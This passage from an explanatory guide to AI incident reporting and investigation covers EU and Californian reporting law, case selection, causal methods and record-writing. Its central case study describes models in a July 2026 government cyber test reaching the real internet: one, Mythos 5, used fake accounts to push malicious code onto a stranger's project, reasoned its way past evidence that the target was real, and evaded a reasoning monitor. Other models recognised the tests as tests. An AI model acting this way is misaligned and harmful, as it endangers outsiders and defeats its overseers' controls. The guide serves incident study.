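- serious harm to property or the environment.

A provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The rules also protect evidence that often disappears, by barring the provider, until it has told the authorities, from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

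Curators will see little of what is reported under the EU's reporting duty, because the authorities must treat what they obtain as confidential. The duty also doesn't cover near misses, since an incident counts only if it leads to harm. It will have little effect for some time, because the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission had drafted guidance and a reporting template for a start in August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to systems inside regulated products from August 2, 2028.

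Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office and the public. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The act itself leaves one possible gap, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the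 market. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The public knows the details of the Hugging Face case because OpenAI and others published accounts of it, and a report to the AI Office alone would not have made those details public.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They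 also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated summaries every year, starting in 2027. These summaries may show that deception by models is becoming more common, but they are unlikely to explain any single case well enough to teach from.

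NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Reporting is a formal notification to a government body, while sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, meant for collective learning. Both laws mainly provide for reporting. Turri would like a mandatory federal repository of first-hand, validated reports, with a channel that removes the names of engineers who submit them. Aviation has had a confidential channel for decades, and Turri and Dzombak count more than a million reports in it. Until AI has something similar, curators will depend mostly on voluntary disclosure, lawsuits and the occasional official inquiry.

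### Choosing a set of cases

When a curator prepares material for a law firm whose lawyers have begun to draft court filings with AI, it is better to start from the lawyers' work than to search a database for the most notorious cases. The curator can list the decisions the lawyers control, such as which tool to use, who checks a draft and when. Any incident whose outcome depended on one of those decisions is a candidate, even if it is obscure. A well-known case about something else, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match, probably isn't.

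For each candidate incident, the curator should write down at least two explanations and look for evidence that favours one over the other. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer may not have known that the tool could invent precedents, or may have known but had no quick way to look the cases up. Training would help with the first problem and a better database subscription with the second. Evidence in the case file suggests that both played a part. A newspaper paragraph about a lawyer who "relied on ChatGPT" would fit either explanation. An incident known only from a report like that can still show that the harm is real, but the curator should not use it to teach a cause.

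The curator needs several cases with the same mechanism in different surroundings, because readers of a single case may mistake its details for the lesson. For example, an AI medical scribe that adds a false claim of drug use to a patient's file seems to have little in common with an invented legal precedent. But in both cases, fluent text may have entered an official document without anyone checking it against the source. The curator has to confirm the mechanism from the evidence for each case, which is sometimes impossible. Paeth and colleagues mention investigations that group many crashes of the same car model without the technical detail to tell them apart, so a reader cannot know whether the crashes had the same cause.

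Some of the cases should be near misses. If a colleague notices an invented precedent the evening before filing, the firm can learn nearly as much as it would from a public embarrassment. Near misses are probably more common than disasters, and people are often more willing to talk about them. However, they are hard to find in public records. The AIID normally treats an invented citation caught in a private draft before use as an ordinary product error, so the firm will have to collect its own near misses. It may need persuading, because people in the experiment by Lea and colleagues thought harmless incidents were less worth investigating.

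The curator should also include comparable cases that went well, which is the step people are most likely to skip.

### Why failures alone mislead

Suppose the curator finds 20 filings with invented precedents, and in 16 of them the lawyer was writing within a day of the deadline. This suggests that rushing may cause the error. To check, the curator examines 200 AI-drafted filings whose precedents were all real. The counts below are hypothetical.

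| Condition | 20 filings with invented precedents | 200 sound filings |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer drafted within a day of the deadline | 16 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Nobody opened the cited cases | 18 (90%) | 50 (25%) |

Lawyers write many filings at the last minute, and the rushed ones were no more likely to go wrong. If these 220 filings were all that the firm had drafted with AI, the error rate was about 9% for both the rushed ones (16 in 176) and the rest (4 in 44). Checking made a large difference, with an error rate of 26% (18 in 68) when nobody opened the cited cases and about 1% (2 in 152) when somebody did. A curator who had only the 20 failures would have seen that 16 were rushed and 18 were unchecked, and could not have told which condition was linked to the errors.

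Looking only at failures can also hide a real cause. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 after launching in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle flight. Before the launch, engineers had discussed whether cold weather damaged the rubber seals in its boosters. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found no clear pattern when it compared only the earlier flights with damaged seals, because damage had occurred in both warm and cool conditions. The pattern appeared once the commission added the flights without damage. All four launches with seals at 63°F (17°C) or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

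Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable. It is easy to make with AI incident databases because they contain almost nothing but failures. Atherton and McGregor make a version of the same point when they warn about safety rates.

The comparison can miss a contributing factor that is equally common in both groups. All 220 filings involved an AI tool, so AI use cannot distinguish the bad filings from the good ones, yet without it there would have been hardly any invented precedents. A difference between the groups also does not prove a cause. Lawyers who skip the check might also use a worse tool, and the tool could explain the difference. The curator can use the table to decide where to look for a mechanism, but the table does not establish one.

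Public sources of successful cases are scarce. Turri suggests linking incident reports to the registers in which some governments list the AI systems they use, and a catalogue called Where in the World is AI? includes helpful systems as well as harmful ones. But the registers and the catalogue describe systems, and contain little information about how people worked with them on an ordinary day. The law firm's own archive is a better source. The curator can draw twenty or thirty sound filings at random, before finding out which were rushed or unchecked, and then ask the same questions about them as about the failures.

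## Working out causes

Comparing failures with sound cases can suggest where a cause lies, but an investigator still has to work out how it produced the harm in a particular incident. The investigator usually reconstructs what each party knew and when, lists the contributing factors, and asks whether the harm would have happened without each one. The investigator then looks for a rival explanation and states how sure they are of their own. AI incident investigators have an advantage over air crash investigators because they can often run the system again with one condition changed.

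### The July 2026 test

The fullest example so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it put seven models through hacking exercises that required them to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Some of them instead acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, counts 19 such actions in 122 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

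In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed and AISI knows of no real harm, so this was a near miss.

Two inquiries came out on October 23, 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's own inquiry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in which the model went beyond the intended scope.

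### What each party knew, and when

A useful timeline gives the time of each event, what each party could see at that moment, and the document that proves it. Such a timeline can help counter hindsight bias.

AISI's security team discovered its own incident on July 28. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during three earlier security exercises, one of which involved Mythos 5. Unless Anthropic had told AISI privately, the testers did not have that warning, but somebody who reads about both cases in October could easily conclude that AISI had ignored it.

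The testers knew that the models could reach the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what models can do. The testers had not told the models to avoid social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access. AISI told Cyber Daily that it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, needed such an instruction. According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions for some exercises mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. The testers presumably didn't know about this mistake.

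An outside developer looked at the submitted code and warned that it was malicious. The developer probably did not know that it came from a government test, and so had nobody to contact. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the activity began.

An investigator can list exactly what text the model had in front of it at each step, which no one can do for a human witness. But the model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what it believed. Anthropic treated it as one in its July disclosure, which judged three incidents to be closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment of those three cases and a fourth, saying that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

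AISI had been more cautious, saying in August that it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). A timeline should therefore record that the model's reasoning described the maintainer as simulated, and leave open whether the model believed it.

### Listing the factors

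It is best to list factors from the model outwards, because the ones furthest from the harm are the easiest to forget.

Mythos 5 kept pursuing a route that led to a stranger, and something in its training may have made that more likely. Its standing instructions included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", and its notes described real people as "personas". The people running the test did not stop the activity for three days. The test went ahead with open internet access, disabled filters, some exercises that had no permitted solution, and no rule about strangers.

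Further from the incident itself, Anthropic says its pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. At the regulator's level, an investigator would ask whether anybody outside AISI had reviewed how it contained its tests. Järviniemi and colleagues do not address this because they consider only the model's alignment.

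### Three methods compared

Several established methods help investigators find such factors. The simplest is the "five whys", which the Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno made famous. The investigator asks why the harm happened, then why that cause arose, and so on about five times. For the July test, a team might answer that a stranger received malicious code because Mythos 5 had picked that project as a way into the exercise. It did so because permitted means had failed, and they failed because the instructions mistakenly ruled out the right route. The mistake remained because nobody checked for it. The lesson would be to check the instructions.

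Another team might start from the open internet connection and end with a rule about isolating tests. Both chains could be right, but the method encourages each team to stop at the end of its own. Alan Card (2017) makes this objection in *The problem with '5 whys'*, which argues that health services should abandon the method. That seems too harsh for a small near miss that a team wants to discuss in half an hour, as long as the team follows more than one chain.

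The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised the AcciMap in the 1990s. It is a diagram with government at the top, followed by regulators, company management, local managers, staff and finally equipment, and lines join each factor to those it influenced. An investigator who has to fill every level will probably notice management's policy on internet access as well as the model's conduct. However, drawing a line between two factors doesn't test whether one influenced the other, and an AcciMap seldom explains why a decision looked sensible to the person who made it.

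Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control in her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Investigators apply it to an accident using a procedure called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). They diagram who controls what, what instructions each controller gives, and what feedback it receives. For each controller, they then ask what it did, what it should have done, and why its action seemed right at the time.

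A CAST analysis of the July test would identify the testers' assumption that alignment training made an explicit ban unnecessary, and the lack of any signal that could have corrected them before July 28. CAST can find such problems even when every component worked as designed. But it takes longer and requires access to people and internal documents, so a journalist or database editor could seldom do it properly. A control diagram also can't explain what happens inside a neural network.

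In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2014) applied AcciMap and STAMP to the same English train derailment. The AcciMap analysis was more succinct, while the STAMP analysis showed more clearly how the parts of the system affected one another. For a serious AI incident, it seems sensible to do the analysis with CAST if investigators have enough access, and to show readers something closer to an AcciMap.

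### Why investigators disagree

An investigator's method influences which causes they find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight investigation manuals. All eight used much the same model of accidents, in which a chain of events combines with hidden weaknesses. They generally directed investigators to human, technical, organisational and information factors. The paper argues that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its manual, and that those causes then become the list of things to fix. Because the study examined only manuals, it cannot show how closely investigators follow them.

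Using the same method doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators using a common methodology* (Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway, 2012), investigators independently applied one technique to the same accident and reached different findings. A single analyst's diagram is therefore only one reading of the evidence. For an important case, two people should analyse the file separately, then compare notes and look for more evidence where they disagree.

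The way AISI divided its own work fits Lundberg and colleagues' argument. One part of the institute worked on containment and monitoring and found things to fix there, while Järviniemi and colleagues looked for alignment failures and found those. They acknowledge that alignment is only part of the explanation, but someone who reads only their paper could conclude that the model was the whole problem.

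### Would it have happened anyway?

Investigators can test some factors by reasoning alone. Without an internet connection, no stranger could have received the code, so the connection was necessary for the incident. Anthropic concludes the same about its four incidents.

The disabled filters are almost as clear a cause. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents in its September assessment. The July conduct was similar enough that the filters would probably have blocked much of it too.

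The impossible exercises are harder to judge. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with the faulty instructions. To interpret that figure, one would need to know how often the model does this in the same exercises with correct instructions.

Investigators of ordinary accidents usually have to stop at this kind of argument. With AI, they can often do the experiment.

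### Running the system again

In the invented benefits case, the office could submit the disabled man's file to the same AI system again, once unchanged and once with his old address. If only the version with the new address was flagged for fraud, the change of address very probably caused the flag. The office can't test the clerk this way, because the clerk now knows what happened, but it could show the file to other clerks on two different screens.

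AISI did something similar on a larger scale. An agent on a long task runs out of room for its full history, so it periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers recreated the summary that Mythos 5 would have continued from just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

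The model continued from each version for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied realistic responses to its actions, and nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, ranging from zero to 16 clarifications. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay, counting preparation as well as attempts. This rules out the most charitable explanation, that Mythos 5 continued only because it had no indication that the maintainer was real. It also rules out the word "personas" as a necessary cause, though an investigator with only the original log might well have blamed it.

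The researchers then added a section that told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. The attack continued in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find it concerning that the number was not zero, but the drop from 25 to 3 is also the largest effect of any change they report for Mythos 5. The 16 clarifications had already included a statement that the maintainer was not an authorised target, which made no difference, so the direct order seems to have caused the drop. This suggests that the testers' decision to leave such orders out contributed to the attack.

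Anthropic had used the same technique, which it calls resampling, for its September assessment. Mythos 5 stopped its attack only after unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, identified its target as a real company in its reasoning but treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. The two incidents would look similar in a database but would need different corrections.

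### How many reruns are enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different endings. One rerun proves very little.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company reruns an incident 50 times and harm follows in 14 runs (28%). It changes one condition, reruns it another 50 times, and harm follows in 3 (6%). The difference is 22 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is

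√(0.28 × 0.72 / 50 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 50) ≈ 0.072, or 7.2 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives roughly 8 to 36 points. The change almost certainly helped, but the company can't tell whether it helped a little or a lot. Four times as many reruns would halve the width of the interval.

If the company reran each version only ten times, it might see harm in three runs before the change and one after. The drop would be 20 percentage points, almost the same as with more reruns, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −14 to 54, so the change might even have increased harm.

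A few harmless reruns of an incident are weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If the true rate of harm is 28%, three reruns will all be harmless 37% of the time (0.72³). A team that tests many changes also risks mistaking chance for a real effect. If it tests 20 changes that do nothing, it should expect about one to appear to work at the usual 5% threshold, so it should repeat any promising result with fresh runs.

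AISI's samples of 25 are small, but the drop from 25 attacks to 3 is far too large to be chance. The samples are less useful for estimating exact rates, since even 25 attacks in 25 replays is compatible with a true rate of about 87%.

The outcome of the original incident may also be due to chance. In one of Anthropic's September cases, an internal research model realised that it was attacking real systems and stopped. In most of the reruns it carried on, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck rather than because of that realisation.

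### Where replays fall short

A rerun tests the original system only if the same version still exists. AISI and Anthropic could run Mythos 5 with its filters off months after the incident. Most organisations can't rerun a system that long afterwards, because providers retire old versions and sometimes update a product without changing its name. If the benefits office's vendor has replaced its model since the payments stopped, submitting the file again tests a different system.

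The investigator also needs the prompt, the settings, any documents the system retrieved, and the responses it got from other software. If the organisation didn't save these, the investigator has to guess what they were. Even with detailed transcripts, AISI had to simulate how the outside world would respond to new actions.

Even when logs exist, they can mislead. Some of AISI's replays produced summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and between 15% and 45% of these transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. A refusal also appeared in the original incident. The researchers think the refusals came from a separate model that writes the summaries. If so, an investigator who had only the summaries could have wrongly concluded that Mythos 5 hesitated.

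The biggest difficulty is that a model may suspect it is being tested. In a second experiment, AISI placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. In 89% of the runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning included a correct statement that the responses it was getting were fabricated. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the July replays for a similar reason.

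Such suspicion can distort the results in either direction. A model that treats its targets as unreal may attack more than it would in real use, while one that realizes its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual.

The findings also depended on how the researchers worded their questions. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in three models.

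### Looking for a rival explanation

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its reasoning favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave arguments they judged invalid. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Some arguments were circular, such as the claim that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route left must be part of it. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

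The researchers deserve credit for testing other explanations. One was that Mythos 5 simply reasons badly, but less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid arguments. Another was that new evidence justified Mythos 5 in calling the maintainer simulated more often as an attack went on. To check this, the researchers had another model assess what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 replays. The new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, counted neither way in six, and supported a link in only one.

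The people who compiled the list of invalid arguments knew that the maintainer was real. A bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is right, so hindsight may partly explain why all the errors they found supported the same conclusion.

In its September work, Anthropic avoided some of this problem by giving fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses from one of the model's own incidents, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies were much more likely to read the responses as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. This test is close to giving a file to a colleague who doesn't know how the incident ended, and its result makes biased reasoning a considerably more believable cause.

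Another possible explanation is that the 16 clarifications failed because they came too late. All the replays began when the attack was already under way, and the summary listed earlier steps against the same maintainer. According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two inquiries, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Replays from an earlier point could show whether timing was the cause. If it was, testers would do well to give the same facts at the start of a task.

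The cause in training is still unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded reasoning that helps complete tasks, whether or not it is true, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic, which had access, found no single root cause. It saw biased reasoning in some training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of Järviniemi and colleagues' idea. The habit could still have come from an earlier stage of training, or Anthropic's measure could have missed it.

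The two organisations also disagree about why newer models behave better. In AISI's 100 exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's September replication of its own incident, severe misconduct rates were about 80% for Mythos 5 and 30% for the two newer models. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may explain the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that newer models behave well because they recognise the test.

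AISI's caution seems right. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The gap between 1% and 30% for the same model also suggests that results depend heavily on the scenario. METR, an independent evaluator, is due to review the July transcripts. This is welcome because Anthropic made the model and AISI ran the test, so both have an interest in the answer.

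### Saying how sure one is

Investigators should grade each causal claim separately, because one may be established beyond doubt while another is still a guess. Stating what evidence would change each grade also helps. The following grades seem reasonable given what AISI and Anthropic have published.

| Claim about the July test | Confidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Without open internet access, no stranger would have been a target | Very high | Hardly anything |
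| Mythos 5 did not continue merely for lack of information about the maintainer | High, for the stage at which replays began | Replays from an earlier stage |
| An explicit ban would have prevented most attacks of this kind | Moderate | Replays with only the ban added, in the original instructions |
| Newer models behave better because of better training | Low | Tests that the models do not recognise as tests |
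| Rewards for finishing tasks caused the biased reasoning | Low | Experiments that change the training |

### When "misaligned" ends the inquiry

Accident investigators have long complained about reports that end with "human error". Such a report is a blame story, and so is an AI inquiry that stops at "the model was misaligned". That phrase may mean only that the model did something its developers didn't want, which was already known. The label would fit both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, although clues about authorisation restrained one much more than the other. Only the developer can retrain a model, so the only lesson for a company that uses it would be to wait for the next version.

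An inquiry can also stop too early when it finds an operational cause. In July, Anthropic blamed operations for the incidents, and better isolation would have prevented them. But it would not have revealed how Mythos 5 treats evidence that gets in the way of its task, which matters wherever the model needs internet access to do its work. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves, and that people who give models long, unsupervised tasks still need to understand why the models go wrong.

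A finding of misalignment is useful when the investigator can say under what conditions the misalignment appears and how it leads to harm. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in the September assessment, because the monitor concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated. A company that has never trained a model can apply this lesson by checking which outside systems its agents contacted as well as reading the agents' explanations.

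## Writing the record

Readers of an incident report may propose quite different remedies depending on how the writer tells the story. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae tested this in *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) by giving 93 construction company staff different reports of the same accident.

### One accident, three reports

In September 2017, a fitter on a London building site knocked a 3.8 kg tool off a bolt, and it fell 16 metres through a gap in the scaffolding. It landed about three metres from an insulation crew and hit nobody.

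Each participant received one of three reports at random and had to propose three corrective actions. The first was the company's real report with the names changed. It presented the accident as a single chain of events and focused on what the fitters had not done. For example, they had listed tool lanyards and drop mats in their own risk assessment but used neither. The second was a systems report, with a one-paragraph summary followed by the strengths and weaknesses of five parts of the job, such as the morning briefing and the equipment. The third contained an account from each of the people involved, followed by a list of the constraints they had worked under.

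| Actions that readers proposed | Linear report | Systems report | Several accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at people | 27 (27.6%) | 8 (8.0%) | 5 (5.2%) |
| – of which punishment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| – of which remarks on what people did wrong | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Changes to the physical workplace | 7 | 16 | 6 |

Only readers of the linear report proposed punishment, including "Immediate dismissal of mechanical crew". More than half of their 27 actions aimed at people were just remarks, such as "Workers should have used the tool lanyards". With all such remarks excluded, readers of the linear report still proposed the most actions aimed at people, with 12, compared with two after the systems report and one after the several accounts.

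This is hard to interpret, mainly because the reports contained different facts. According to the third report, a noisy generator had drowned out the briefing, the site's mats had no rings to tie them down, and one fitter was on his nineteenth twelve-hour day in a row. It also described how the scaffold's design had called for netting, which the scaffolders never fitted because managers had moved them on to meet a deadline worth £20 million. The linear report mentioned none of this, so its readers could hardly have suggested moving the generator, for example.

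The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the facts. Heraghty and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that came closer to isolating wording, in which people favoured more policing when a text called crime a "beast" and more social reform when it used "virus" instead. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing that result, so the effect of wording alone is doubtful.

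The first author wrote both alternative reports, worked for one of the companies, and did the coding used in the analysis. A second coder agreed closely, and both coded blind, although an action that mentions the generator largely reveals which report its writer had read. The authorship seems the bigger problem, because a researcher who hoped the two alternative reports would work wrote them, while the linear report was an ordinary one from a company's files. A very good linear report might have done better.

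The evidence of a difference is still fairly good, even though the test treated nearly 300 actions as independent when only 93 people supplied them. In the worst case, where each person's actions were all of one kind, the effective sample would be a third as large and the p-value would rise from below 0.001 to roughly 0.02. The finding on punishment is weaker. The chance that everyone who proposed one of the four punishments happened to have the linear report is about 1% if four people proposed them, but about 11% if only two did.

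Readers who proposed fewer actions aimed at people did not always propose better ones. Half of the proposals from readers of the several accounts concerned general practices, such as safety talks and site coordination, and many of those depend on people's memory. Readers of the systems report proposed more than twice as many physical changes as either of the other groups. A writer who wants readers to change the workplace should probably describe it part by part, and use people's own accounts to explain why their actions made sense to them.

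The general result probably applies to AI incidents too, since readers of any record can only propose fixes for what the writer mentioned. But if the facts matter more than the wording, careful phrasing won't make up for a record that has no room for them.

### How the AIID's editors write

The AI Incident Database's records are very short, and its editors follow detailed rules. Atherton and McGregor published version 2 of their guide in October 2026. Their test for including an incident, which they call a "but-for question", is whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. The test is deliberately loose because it decides what belongs in the database. It does little to explain an incident, since a dozen other conditions would usually pass it too.

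The rules for wording a claim depend on who has confirmed it. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" for claims in the press or in a pending lawsuit. If a company admits an event, editors state it directly but stay cautious about disputed causes. If a court or regulator has formally found a violation, editors say so and may name the court or regulator. If a case settles without an admission, editors still call the wrongdoing "alleged".

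These distinctions protect people from unproven accusations and keep an archive accurate, but they are less useful to someone who wants to learn about causes. For example, in "the agent reportedly deleted the database after misreading an instruction", the reader can't tell whether the doubt concerns the deletion, the misreading or the link between them.

Atherton and McGregor suggest a pattern for the 500-character description: on a certain date, somebody used an AI system in a certain setting, where it did something that caused harm, and then somebody responded. The pattern usefully includes the mechanism, but it begins with an actor. Heraghty and colleagues point out that English speakers tend to say "John dropped the vase" where a Spanish or Japanese speaker might say that the vase broke itself, and they think the English habit draws attention to the person. An editor can easily avoid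 this by starting with the system or the setting.

Atherton and McGregor list hindsight bias as a common editorial bias. Their remedy is to "Preserve the chronology and distinguish what was known at each stage."

This rule is better than a warning because it gives the editor something to do. It resembles the reconstruction of earlier judgments, which has some experimental support. But a 500-character paragraph has almost no room to explain who knew what and when, and the guide makes notes on chronology optional and asks editors to keep them brief. An editor who follows the rule will avoid writing that a company "ignored" a danger it had not yet heard of, but the reader still won't learn what the company did know. The rule also doesn't cover the choice of which true facts to include, which is how hindsight affected the Wikipedia articles on disasters.

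### Whether so short a record can carry a lesson

There are good reasons to keep causal lessons out of the database's descriptions. Most records rest on press coverage from the first days after an incident, when nobody outside the company knows the cause. Even a company with full logs can get the cause wrong, as Anthropic's withdrawn explanation of July 2026 showed. A volunteer with three news articles would be more likely to make a mistake, which others would then cite as a finding.

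A lesson also needs to state when it applies. "Always have two people in a test car" is sensible advice for some tests and pointless for others, and there is no space to say which. Writing lessons takes work, too. When Paeth and colleagues described the database's classification scheme for technical causes in 2024, volunteers and researchers had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

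When a record leaves out the cause, readers tend to blame whoever it names, and many of them will never open the source reports. The rules exclude only technical claims that the sources don't establish, so an editor can state a mechanism once an official investigation has established it.

The best compromise is to state the mechanism in the record when somebody with access to the evidence has established it, and otherwise to write "The cause is not publicly known", which might stop some readers from inventing one. The lesson belongs in a separate supplement with a named author and a date, where the author can argue for it and revise it without altering the archive.

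### The Tempe crash

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much a writer can say in 500 characters. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings 20 months later. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains second-by-second data from the car.

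The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car's software calculated that a collision was coming only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, because a false alarm could otherwise cause a violent manoeuvre. The safety driver, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, got no alert during that second. When it ended, the braking that the software allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and in such cases the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gently. The car was doing 39 mph when it hit the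 pedestrian.

The safety driver had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, towards where she kept her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

An editor who relied on one short source could easily miss half of this. Fortune (2019) reported that the software made no allowance for jaywalkers, which suggests a programming failure. The NTSB's one-page summary, which has the same title as its full report, gives the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It leaves out two of Uber's decisions that the full report covers in detail. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

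### Two versions of the same record

Here is a blame version of the record:

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only a second before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react. The pedestrian had taken methamphetamine. Federal investigators named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

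Every sentence agrees with the NTSB's findings. A company that runs test cars would learn from it to hire drivers who don't watch television. A causal version might read:

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory emergency braking and relied on a lone safety driver, who was looking at her phone. Uber rarely checked its in-car video for phone use. The company later turned the emergency braking back on and put a second person in each car.

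Both versions fit within 500 characters. The differences between them are as follows.

The revision replaces "outside a crosswalk" with "pushing a bicycle", which helps to explain why the software kept changing its label for the woman. "Outside a crosswalk" is true, and it is relevant because the software did not account for people crossing there, but without that explanation readers learn only that she broke a rule.

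The causal version leaves out "instead of watching the road". That phrase compares what the driver did with what she should have done, much like the remarks about lanyards in Heraghty and colleagues' experiment. The obvious response to it is to tell drivers to watch the road, which Uber had already done. The causal version still includes the fact that she was looking at her phone, but places it after the decisions that had made her attention the last defence.

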